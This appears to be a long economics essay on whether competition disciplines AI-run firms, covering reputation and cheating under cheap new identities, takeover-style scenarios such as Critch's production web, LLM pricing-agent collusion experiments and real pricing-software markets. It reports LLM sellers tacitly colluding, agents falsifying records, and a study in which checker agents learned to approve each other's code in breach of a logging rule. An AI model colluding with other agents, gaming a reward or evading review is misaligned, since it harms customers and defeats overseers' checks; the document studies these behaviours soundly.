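Suppose an honest firm charges 8.30 and a newcomer offers what looks like the same product for 8.20. If customers switch, the honest firm has to match the lower price. It then loses the premium that made honesty worthwhile, and both firms would gain by cheating.

Klein and Leffler answer that well-informed customers would refuse the cheaper offer, because they would realise that a firm earning so little has a reason to cheat. Firms would instead compete by spending on things like advertising, expensive signs or carpets cut to fit one shop. A firm that cheats loses the value of this spending along with its customers, so the spending discourages cheating. Firms keep entering and spending until none earns more than a normal return.

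This requires customers to know roughly what good quality costs. Klein and Leffler accepted that customers often don't, and that a high price may only mean that a firm is inefficient. The problem could be worse while AI is rapidly cutting costs, because a price of 7 might reflect either better software or a worse product. A buying agent that always chose the lowest price for a claimed quality would reward cheats, but one that could estimate production costs could treat a suspiciously low price as a warning.

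A firm may have to put a lot of money at risk to make honesty worthwhile. In the example, cheating saves 3 per unit, so a firm that sells 500 units a day could gain 547,500 if customers took a year to find out. The firm would need to have about that much to lose. But if it has to sink that money into advertising or a brand, entering the market is no longer cheap.

In Baumol's contestable market, a challenger can enter and leave without loss, which lets it discipline an incumbent that overcharges. The same freedom lets a dishonest firm sell poor products and disappear, so making entry and exit cheaper weakens the check on cheating even as it strengthens the check on overcharging.

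### Starting again under a new name

Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating could not return to the same industry under a new name. The founders of an AI-run firm might be able to return by registering another company and copying their agents. If this cost 1,000, the firm in the example could gain 547,500 from cheating each year and start again the next. A higher price would not deter cheating, because the firm would collect that price under every new name.

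Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem among online traders in a 2001 paper on what they called cheap pseudonyms. They showed that people can still cooperate if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built up a good record. A cheat who changes names then has to accept that treatment too, but so does every honest newcomer.

If customers in the example paid newcomers only 5 per unit in their first year, which is the cost of the poor product, a cheat would gain nothing by starting over as a newcomer. But an honest newcomer would lose 3 on every unit that year, or 547,500 in total, and earn it back only through the later premium of 0.30. Starting a firm would again require a large investment, even though AI had made setting one up almost free.

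A refundable deposit would be less of a barrier. A firm could lodge 547,500 with an insurer or a shopping platform. It would lose the money if it cheated and get it back if it left honestly. If the deposit earned interest, an honest firm would lose very little by paying it. But somebody would have to judge reliably whether the firm had cheated, and a small firm might struggle to raise the money.

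Verified identity would also help, by linking a new company to its owners' past conduct. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents have no registration system like those for people and companies. One option they discuss is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered under a person or company responsible for its actions. However, courts may hesitate to hold owners responsible for actions the owners could not foresee or prevent. Another option is to let agents be sued in their own name, which would require them to hold assets that a court could seize.

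Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might erase or falsify records of past conduct. If a firm kept its good record when it was sold, a dishonest buyer could acquire a trusted firm and exploit its customers.

Reputation also fails if everyone knows when a firm will close. In its last period, the firm has no future sales to lose, so customers expect poor quality. The firm then has no reason to be honest in the period before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler point out that reputation can still work if the closing date is uncertain. An AI-run firm set up for a single season would find it harder to earn trust than one with no planned end.

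### Companies that serve one another

So far, dishonest firms have at least needed human customers. Some researchers worry that AI-run firms could eventually prosper without serving people at all.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a hypothetical "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they need nothing from outside the group. They sell people cheap goods for a time, but their AI systems pursue production rather than human welfare. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

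Regulators fail in the story because they can't understand the companies' transactions, and because low prices make it hard to show under antitrust law that consumers have been harmed. In another version, regulators demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries grow quickly, and stricter countries relax their rules to keep up.

The story requires companies to stop serving their owners. An AI manager that remained loyal could automate just as fully, join the same trades and still pay profits to the owners, who would want food and clean water. These payments would slow the company's growth, but not necessarily by much. Suppose two companies of equal size earn 20 per cent a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, while the other pays its owners 2 per cent of its capital each year and grows at 18 per cent. After 50 years, the second company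 has about 30 per cent of their combined capital, and its yearly payments to owners are almost 4,000 times as large as at the start.

Owners might still give up control themselves. If delays for approval were losing business, each board could tell its AI manager to stop asking, even if every board would prefer all companies to keep requiring approval. Critch therefore wanted to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve the AI systems' goals. Audits could help if regulators had AI capable of following the transactions and if countries agreed on common rules. Laws other than antitrust also offer protection, since a company that poisons drinking water can owe damages however cheap its products are.

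### Customers with less to spend

Even if AI managers stayed loyal, customers could lose influence because they had less money to spend. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy serves people largely because it depends on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and by their figures workers have received about 60 per cent of output for over a century. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose much of the income they spend as customers.

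People would also lose influence as workers. A harmful industry that struggles to recruit today could use AI workers instead, and a strike would have little effect on a firm that could replace the strikers. Competition would speed up this shift to AI workers, because companies that kept close human oversight would make decisions more slowly than their rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, like the owners in the growth example. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that even basic goods become unaffordable. This could happen without any firm cheating anyone. Competition could still make firms serve their customers well, but many people would no longer be important customers.

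The argument depends on people losing income from work without gaining enough from elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could still benefit by owning capital or receiving government payments. If AI-run firms were widely owned, former workers would receive profits instead of wages and could keep spending. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would reliably protect people's share, because a state that raised most of its taxes from AI profits would depend less on its citizens.

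Customers might avoid firms that never buy anything from people. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) illustrates this with a trading game between two people and an AI that buys only from itself. The people do best by buying from each other, even if the AI offers better immediate value, because money they spend with the AI never comes back to them. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) reports a related result in which the most powerful AI agents bring no economic benefit to people or weaker AIs in any equilibrium. In a large economy, however, a shopper who turned down a better offer from such a firm would get back almost none of the money they spent elsewhere, so few would have a reason to do so.

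### Machines that make only machines

The most extreme version appears in the September 2025 edition of Hadfield and Koh's survey, which describes an economy where AI produces only more AI and human consumption falls to zero. The result comes from Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which models firms that use machines to produce both goods for people and copies of the machines themselves. An efficient machine makes one copy to replace itself and then makes goods. Occasionally, a copying error creates a machine that makes slightly too many copies.

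If buyers can see exactly how each machine behaves, the market can contain the error. Faulty machines sell for nothing, so firms have no reason to produce more of them. But if buyers have only an imperfect measure of how many copies a machine makes, they can miss small errors. Ely and Szentes prove that, however accurate that measure is, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make nothing for people.

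For example, suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones, and firms destroy all the copies from any machine whose reading an efficient machine could not produce. If a faulty machine makes 1.05 copies, firms catch it 12.5 per cent of the time, which leaves an average of about 0.92 copies, so its type dies out. If it makes 1.01 copies, they catch it only 0.5 per cent of the time, which leaves an average of about 1.005 copies, so its type slowly spreads.

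At that rate, the faulty type needs about 1,400 generations to become a thousand times as numerous. With a measure ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading faulty type would need about 140,000 generations under the same rule. An auditor could also detect faults too small to see in any one machine by averaging the readings from thousands of machines running the same software. This isn't possible in the model, because buyers judge each machine by a single reading.

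Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests other changes to the model that might weaken the result. If costs rose with scale, it would be harder for machines to keep multiplying, and better contracts might give them a reason to produce what people want. *The Selfish Machine* adds that people can select AI systems for obedience, as breeders select animals for tameness, even in a ruthless market. But it accepts that AIs reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger.

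The model also assumes that people can switch machines off but cannot rewrite their software. If they could rewrite it, the final outcome would be hard to sustain. Electricity and machines would cost nothing while people had nothing to consume, so anyone who could program a machine to make food would earn a large profit.

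## Whether collusion between AI sellers survives different rivals and newcomers

Low entry costs protect customers only if newcomers undercut existing firms instead of matching their prices. Experiments in which LLM agents set prices offer some evidence on which is more likely. Most start with identical sellers and then change one thing, such as the sellers' instructions, models or number.

### Two copies of the same model

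*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two LLM agents set prices for competing firms. In each of 300 periods, both agents choose a price at the same time, and a formula divides 100 potential customers between the firms. Each agent can see both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and it can write notes to itself. It doesn't know the formula, can't communicate with its rival and gets no hint that the rival is a machine.

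Each unit costs 1 to supply. A seller that charges p gets a score of exp((2 − p)/0.25), and buying nothing gets a score of 1. Each option's share of the customers is its score divided by the total. If s is a seller's share, the competitive price satisfies

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s).

With two sellers, this price is 1.47, and each seller serves 47 per cent of the customers. A monopolist that owned both products would lose nothing when one took sales from the other, so 2s replaces s in its formula. It would charge 1.93, and 27 per cent of the customers would buy nothing.

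Fish and colleagues ran this market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also told it not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the second added that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales. Pairs of GPT-4 agents priced above the competitive level with either set. The average price was about 1.69 with the second set and substantially higher with the first, which sometimes led to prices above the monopoly level.

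The result also holds for a much newer model. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. The average price was 1.79, and profits were a little less than halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level. In another test, they told GPT-4 agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should make undercutting more attractive. Prices hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

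Those notes suggest why prices stayed high. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the main experiment mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Since an agent's notes may not reflect what drives its choices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, and had it set the next price again. The warning raised prices by about 0.04, and notes that recommended undercutting lowered them by about the same amount.

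Fear of a price war therefore affected prices, but 0.04 is a small part of the gap between 1.47 and the prices the agents charged. The warning had less effect on agents with the first instructions, perhaps because they were already cautious.

The fear may also have been exaggerated. With the first instructions, when one agent cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next period. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one moves permanently to 1.60. Its profit at first rises from about 33 to 36 a period. If the rival keeps responding at the measured rate, it eventually lowers its price by only 0.04, and the seller that undercut it still earns about 35, so by this estimate undercutting would have been profitable. But the measured rate comes from ordinary price changes, and a large cut might have provoked a stronger response.

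### Rivals with different instructions or information

When Fish and colleagues gave one agent the first instructions and its rival the second, both still priced above the competitive level. The agent with the second instructions charged less and earned more. A slightly more aggressive seller can therefore benefit from collusion without ending it.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested larger differences in the same market. Their sellers used a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Each experiment had ten runs. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods at most.

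Two identical sellers that valued future profits settled on a price of 1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price. When the researchers told one of them to care only about its current profit, the average price fell to 1.62, 10 per cent above the competitive price. When both valued future profits but one couldn't see the other's past prices, the average was 1.58, 7 per cent above. In a typical run, the seller that couldn't see past prices kept its own price at 1.60. Its rival tried 1.65 to see whether it would follow, then undercut it at 1.55.

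Both effects follow from the standard theory of collusion. Let each seller earn C per period if they collude and N if they compete, and let a seller that undercuts a colluding rival earn D. Let ρ be the chance that the rival notices, after which both compete forever. With the discount factor δ from before, colluding pays only if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

If C = 2, N = 1 and D = 3, the right-hand side is 1/(1 + ρ). To keep colluding, a seller needs a δ of at least 0.5 if its rival always notices undercutting (ρ = 1), and at least about 0.91 if its rival notices only a tenth of the time (ρ = 0.1). A seller that ignores the future has a δ of zero, so it always undercuts.

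These findings are less reassuring than the percentages suggest. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5-mini, identical sellers charged 2.31. A difference in patience lowered this to 2.00 and a difference in information to 2.09, but even these mismatched pairs charged more than a monopolist would. AI also makes it easier to watch rivals' posted prices, so the difference in information that lowered DeepSeek's prices most may become rarer. Differences in patience seem more likely to last, because a newcomer short of cash has to care about this month's sales.

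A difference in the models' size had almost no effect on the final price. A 32-billion-parameter seller and a 14-billion-parameter one settled at 1.78, although they took more than twice as long as identical sellers. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually moved its price towards that level. When an LLM agent was paired with a program running Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Calvano and colleagues used, prices never stabilised. They ended 2 per cent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above if it was still learning.

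### Rivals that run on different companies' models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used the same demand formula for markets of four sellers, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. In some markets all four sellers used the same model, in others two sellers used one model and two used another, and in one market each seller used a different model. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. In the table, a profit of 0 per cent is the competitive level and 100 per cent is the monopoly level.

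| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% |
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| All four | 1.41 | 2% |

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Profits in the mixed markets averaged 31 per cent on this scale, compared with 40 per cent in the single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two sellers on Gemini and two on Claude came closer to monopoly profits than four sellers on either model. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose quantities instead of prices, and mixed pairs of models colluded about as much as identical pairs.

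Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Half of its runs ended near the competitive outcome. This may be because one erratic seller, GPT-5 nano, kept the others from coordinating, rather than because the models were different. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT-5 nano settled on stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it.

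The sellers that kept prices high gained less than the rivals that undercut them. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle at a high price. In markets split between Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That small difference gave the DeepSeek sellers 87 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, compared with 59 per cent for the Gemini sellers. After the first 30 periods, a Gemini seller that was undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time.

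Selection among firms could therefore weaken this kind of collusion. If firms copied whichever model earned more, those using Gemini would switch to DeepSeek. Once all four had switched, the average price would be about 1.51 instead of 1.82, and every firm would earn less than before. Lee did not let firms switch models and did not test markets with three sellers on one model and one on another, so this sequence is plausible but untested.

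Some of the high prices were mistakes. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. Under the demand formula, a fifth seller charging 1.50 would win about 87 per cent of potential customers and earn 44 a period, compared with the roughly 3 that each of the others had been earning. A newcomer should find such a market easy to enter if it tries a lower price. Sellers running on stronger models might also discover the mistake themselves, since Lee set every model to reason as little as possible.

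How a firm uses a model can matter as much as which model it picks. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets in which the cheapest seller wins every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. LLM agents that set a new price each period, after seeing what their rivals had charged, could keep prices high. Other agents saw a summary of past results and periodically chose the probability of charging each possible price. When these agents faced each other, prices fell towards the competitive level.

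When the two kinds of agent met, one could keep its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less, which kept both prices above cost. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win back customers, then raised it again. Regulators who looked only at the models and their instructions would miss these differences. Against older pricing algorithms, LLM agents often earned more by undercutting rivals that were still learning, so a seller that adopts an LLM agent may at first bring prices down.

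### A third, fourth and fifth seller

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five copies of the same DeepSeek model. They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and found prices 36 per cent above it with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. But the competitive price falls when there are more sellers, so the table compares each market's price with the competitive price for that number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula. The last column shows how far the sellers' price was from the competitive price towards the monopoly price.

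| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price charged | Distance towards monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

Adding a third seller raised the price to exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge. A fourth and a fifth seller weakened collusion, but with five the price was still about 15 per cent above the competitive level. That figure probably understates the problem, because it averages only the lowest price in each run's final period, and the five sellers never settled on a common price. The number of sellers needed to restore competition also depends on the AI model. Lee's four Claude sellers came much closer to monopoly profits than Keppo's four DeepSeek sellers came to the monopoly price.

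The additional sellers in these markets were copies of the others. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, instead added a third seller that was not an AI agent and picked a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 in every period. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1, with the first instructions from Fish and colleagues, charged 1.73 on average as the only sellers and 1.33 when the third seller was present. With the second instructions, their average price was 1.40 as the only sellers and 1.29 with the third.

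Some of this fall would happen with any third seller, because one more product takes customers from the other two. Garra calculated that the random seller's presence lowers the competitive price for the AI sellers from 1.47 to 1.39. Their actual prices fell from well above the competitive price to slightly below it, so the extra competition explains only part of the change. The fall was also larger than under two other measures Garra tested. A warning that a regulator was watching lowered the price from 1.73 to 1.58, and deducting a penalty for overpricing from the sellers' profits lowered it to 1.51. Garra ran each version only seven times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

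The random seller had this effect even though its average price, 1.47, was higher than what the AI sellers ended up charging. It never followed when they raised their prices, so they could not draw it into a higher price. By the demand formula, it would earn about 10 a period and the two AI sellers about 12 each, compared with 31 each when they had the market to themselves. A newcomer with no pricing skill could therefore have made money while helping customers.

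A third seller raised prices in Keppo's study and lowered them in Garra's. The two studies used different models and instructions, but the most likely explanation is that Keppo's newcomer reacted to the other sellers' prices and Garra's did not. This also fits two other findings. LLM agents could not draw the Q-learning program into a stable high price, and in Lee's study, sellers on different models often colluded so long as they responded to one another.

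Garra's experiment therefore shows how a newcomer could help customers, but not whether newcomers would choose to. A profit-seeking AI newcomer would probably react to its rivals' prices, as the other AI sellers did. Some firms might have reasons not to react. For example, a customer-owned firm could commit to a fixed margin, and a discount chain might have built its brand on never raising prices. Even one such firm might benefit people who never buy from it.

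Theoretical work supports this. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, by Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, finds that one seller using a no-regret strategy can break collusion between algorithms. In the earlier example where prices stayed high despite a no-regret seller, the rival had chosen its own prices specifically to push that seller's prices up. A newcomer may lower prices only until the incumbents adapt to it.

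### A seller that takes another's place

The third seller in Garra's experiment appears to have been in the market from the start, whereas a real newcomer faces incumbents that have already learned one another's habits. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) came closer to this situation by replacing a firm partway through a run.

Cahyono's small pilot used the market from Fish and colleagues with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. Five pairs of sellers set prices for 30 periods. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding once both sellers had twice charged between 1.70, which is halfway from the competitive to the monopoly price, and 20 per cent above the monopoly price. Three of the five pairs met this test, and the other two stayed above the monopoly price. Cahyono then continued each market for ten more periods in three ways: with the same sellers, with one seller's memory wiped to make it in effect a new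 firm, and with both memories wiped.

In the three colluding markets, both original sellers stayed within the collusive range in all 30 additional periods. When a new firm replaced one seller, both sellers were in that range in only nine of the 30 periods, and when new firms replaced both, in only one. Customers did not benefit, because replacing a seller ended the collusion by raising prices. The new firms opened near the highest price mentioned in their instructions, which was above the monopoly price.

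Cahyono concluded that the pilot was not a usable test, because a new agent did not begin with competitive prices that the market could return to. The pilot is also limited evidence about real entry, because a new firm had no record of past prices, whereas a real newcomer would look at what its rivals were charging before opening. The test also lasted only ten periods after the replacement. Lee's sellers opened high too, with average first prices between 1.87 and 3.00, but the markets that settled usually did so within about 30 periods. Cahyono's newcomers might have lowered their prices with more time.

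The pilot still gives a reason to doubt that an AI newcomer will automatically undercut the incumbent. An agent may start by testing a high price if it doesn't know how many customers it would lose. In a real market this would often be harmless to customers, because they could keep buying from the incumbent. But it would waste the newcomer's first weeks, when it most needs sales to recover its entry costs.

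Cahyono's main experiment had more data but did not involve prices. Pairs of agents checked each other's computer code and were allowed to approve the work only after reading its complete log. The messages were too short to hold a log, so an honest agent always had to refuse. But agents were rewarded when their verdict matched whether the work was correct, which usually favoured approval. Over time many pairs began approving each other's work without the log, and Cahyono then replaced one member of the pair.

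The newcomer often learned to break the rule if the reward continued, but never broke it if the reward had stopped, even though its partner often did. With GPT-6-Luna, pairs with one experienced agent were breaking the rule together within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with two of 15 runs when both agents were new. With Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and four of 15. DeepSeek pairs broke the rule together in every run, with or without an experienced agent. Newcomers running on a different model from their partner's also joined in the rule-breaking in 69 of 90 runs.

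The version in which the reward continues is closer to a market, because high prices stay profitable after one firm leaves. It suggests that a newcomer may pick up the incumbents' habits faster than two new firms would develop them. The comparison with pricing is loose, though, because a firm that matches a high price gives up a chance to take its rival's customers, whereas an agent that approved its partner's work did not. Calvano's Q-learning sellers, which could take each other's customers by cutting prices, lost most of their collusive profit when they met a new partner and then recovered most of it.

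### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments lets a firm decide whether to enter. The researchers choose how many sellers there are, no seller pays to start, and none closes because it has lost money. The experiments therefore can't show whether high prices attract newcomers, or whether fear of a quick response from existing sellers keeps them away. They also can't show whether enough firms would eventually enter a colluding market to make coordination fail.

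Sellers cannot choose the quality of their products either. Fish and colleagues tested a market in which one product was better than the other, but they fixed the difference in advance. Prices stayed above the competitive level, but an agent could not save money by supplying something worse than it had promised. Low prices in these experiments are therefore always good for customers, whereas in a real market they might be a sign of cheating.

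The customers have no memory. The formula divides them up afresh in every period, so a seller that overcharged in one period can win them all back in the next by cutting its price. This leaves out customers who leave in anger and don't return, and customers who stay because switching is expensive. It also leaves out buying agents, which could search for newcomers or sign contracts with them in advance.

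Most of the studies also used small or cheap models. More capable agents might notice that a rival's threats are weak and undercut it, which would lower prices. They might also be better at recognising when collusion would be profitable. Fish and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2 shows that long reasoning doesn't by itself make prices competitive, but it used two identical sellers.

### An experiment that could settle the question

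A better experiment would begin with two AI incumbents whose prices had settled above the competitive level. It would then give twenty other agents some money and a record of the incumbents' prices. In each period, any of the twenty could pay a fixed, nonrefundable fee to enter, and any seller could leave. The market would have to run for several hundred periods after the first entry, so that newcomers had time to learn and fail.

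The demand formula gives different predictions for three of the views. Suppose a firm has to earn 10 a period to justify the cost of entry.

| What happens after entry | Sellers in the end | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers compete | 3 | 1.37 |
| Newcomers join in full collusion | 9 | 2.21 |
| Incumbents drive newcomers out | 2 | up to 1.93 |

If three sellers competed, each would earn about 12. A fourth seller would stay out, because its entry would reduce earnings to about 8 each. With full collusion, nine sellers could earn about 10.7 each. Customers would gain something from the wider choice, but by the formula's measure their total benefit would be less than half what they would get from three competing sellers. In the last case, the price would fall whenever a newcomer arrived and rise again once it left.

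The researchers could then change one condition at a time. Lowering the cost of entry would show whether cheaper entry lowers prices or only attracts more colluding firms. Letting incumbents change their prices only every 30 periods would test whether a fast response is what protects them. Some newcomers should run on the incumbents' model and others on a different one. In further runs, a seller that always charges the competitive price should enter when a newcomer would otherwise have entered. Comparing these runs with the others would separate the effect of having one more seller from the effect of AI newcomers' choices.

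An experiment could test the fourth view by letting sellers choose their quality in secret. A poor product could cost 0.70 to supply instead of 1, and customers would discover its quality only after buying it. In some runs customers would remember nothing, in others each would remember its own purchases, and in others their agents would share records. Sellers caught cheating could pay the entry cost again and return under a new name. If dishonest sellers took over only when customers had no memory, better-informed customers might be enough to protect quality. If dishonest sellers also took over when customers shared records but new names were cheap, the market would need verified identities or deposits as well.

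## What pricing software has done in real markets, and how the law has responded

Economists have now studied pricing software in petrol, online retail and rented housing, where the customers and profits are real. Firms in these markets decide for themselves whether to use the software, which makes its effects harder to identify than in a laboratory, where researchers decide which sellers use AI to set prices. Most of this software is simpler than an LLM agent, and people ran the rest of each business.

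### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time, under a rule meant to help drivers find cheap fuel. The same data also let pricing software track every rival's prices. Software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to stations in 2017, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what then happened to margins.

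No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the economists inferred it from changes in each station's pricing. Clark and Ershov (2023) describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, they looked for sudden shifts in how often it changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest shifts in at least two of these four measures came within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

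Stations that adopted the software might have had better managers or been on busier roads, either of which could have raised their margins anyway. The economists therefore used differences between brands, since a station is more likely to adopt software that its brand's headquarters supports, whatever the local conditions. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average.

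Adopting pricing software did not raise margins at stations without a local rival. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where every station had adopted it than where none had, but they did not rise where only some had. If the software had helped mainly by predicting demand or wholesale costs, margins should also have risen at stations without rivals.

Assad, Clark and colleagues first estimated that margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two petrol stations when both adopted pricing software. In a later draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), they put the rise at about 38 per cent, or 3.2 cents a litre, which is €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. They found no change when only one station adopted the software.

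In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. By then, a station was more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles how Calvano's simulated sellers learned to punish undercutting, though the behavior took far less time to develop at real stations than the simulations suggested.

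The evidence for tacit collusion is therefore fairly strong, though indirect. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the fuel brands or software companies, and they could not see which program each station used. Separate programs may have learned to keep prices high, or one supplier's program may have set prices for competing stations. Clark and Ershov would like competition authorities to take a census of the software to find out.

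### Online sellers

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) studies an online market where pricing software at first lowered prices. Firms that adopted automatic repricing cut their prices by about 17 per cent, and market prices fell by nearly 10 per cent. This supports the optimistic view, because the software made it easier for sellers to undercut one another.

Software suppliers then developed "resetting" strategies to avoid these price wars. These strategies regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that its rivals will follow. Suppose two sellers of a product that costs them 10 undercut each other from 20 down to 12, and one of them then jumps back to 20. If the other's software always sets its price slightly below the cheapest rival's, that price jumps to just below 20, and the undercutting starts again. Customers pay about 16 on average, although the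 sellers appear to be competing almost all the time.

Musolff found that when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. A price of 100 that first fell by 9.67 per cent and then rose by 11.4 per cent would end at about 100.6, so resetting could cancel the original benefit to customers. This comparison is rough because the two estimates may not apply to the same products. Musolff's model also suggests that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price. But price cycles were fairly rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

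The study suggests that a seller programmed to undercut its rivals doesn't necessarily protect customers, because it follows prices up as well as down. The random seller in Garra's experiment broke up collusion because it ignored what the others charged.

### Apartments in the United States

Many American landlords let management companies set their rents, and these companies often use software that recommends a rent for each flat. Until late 2017 the two dominant programs were YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and LRO, owned by Rainmaker. RealPage then bought LRO, after which it supplied more than 95 per cent of the landlords using such software. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 per cent of the recommended rents.

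In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected records of which management companies had adopted the software and when. They matched these with rents and occupancy in large apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings and all of the 20 largest management companies used the software.

The software could affect rents by helping each manager react faster to changes in demand, or by recommending the rents that earn its users the most as a group. The table shows how Calder-Wang and Kim expected to tell these two effects apart.

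| Situation | If the software only speeds up reactions | If users price as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | Users charge less than non-users and have fewer empty flats | Users charge more and have more empty flats |
| Recovery | Users charge more and have more empty flats | Users charge more and have more empty flats |
| More users of the software nearby | Users' rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Users' rents rise and their occupancy falls |

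The recession provided good evidence that landlords with pricing software adjusted rents faster. Between 2008 and 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents than similar buildings without it and filled more of their flats. During the recovery, they charged more and left more flats empty. Renters therefore gained from the software during the recession.

There was also evidence of coordination. Where more nearby buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Faster reactions alone can't explain this pattern. The number of nearby buildings using the other program made no significant difference. But higher costs in neighbourhoods where the software was popular could have produced the same pattern.

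To deal with that problem, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They then calculated how far above cost a manager would set rents if acting alone, and if maximising the joint profit of everyone using the same program. Subtracting each markup from actual rents gives two sets of implied costs. If an explanation is correct, its implied costs should be unrelated to circumstances that affect a building's pricing power but not its costs. Among users of each program, joint pricing met this condition significantly better than independent pricing from 2009 to 2017. They found no significant coordination between the two programs.

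Joint pricing added an estimated $25 a month to the rent of each flat on RealPage's two programs in 2019. RealPage's figures imply that the programs covered about 4.2 million flats, so the total is about $105 million a month, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. The paper's annual figure, $1.5 billion, is higher than its monthly one implies. If RealPage had fully combined the two programs, the estimated increase would have been about $53 a month for each flat. These figures leave out non-users, who may also have raised their rents as competition weakened.

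Other estimates vary widely. The White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimated the effect at $70 a month per flat and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol explain why the effect might be small in an article on the PYMNTS website. When most buildings are nearly full, a landlord who raises rents loses few tenants to rivals, because the rivals have little room for them. Coordination then adds little to what landlords could charge without it.

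Some of the effect on rents may also come from shared data alone, without coordination. In economic theory, shared data can change rents even if every landlord acts independently. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), makes this point and proposes a method for separating this effect from collusion.

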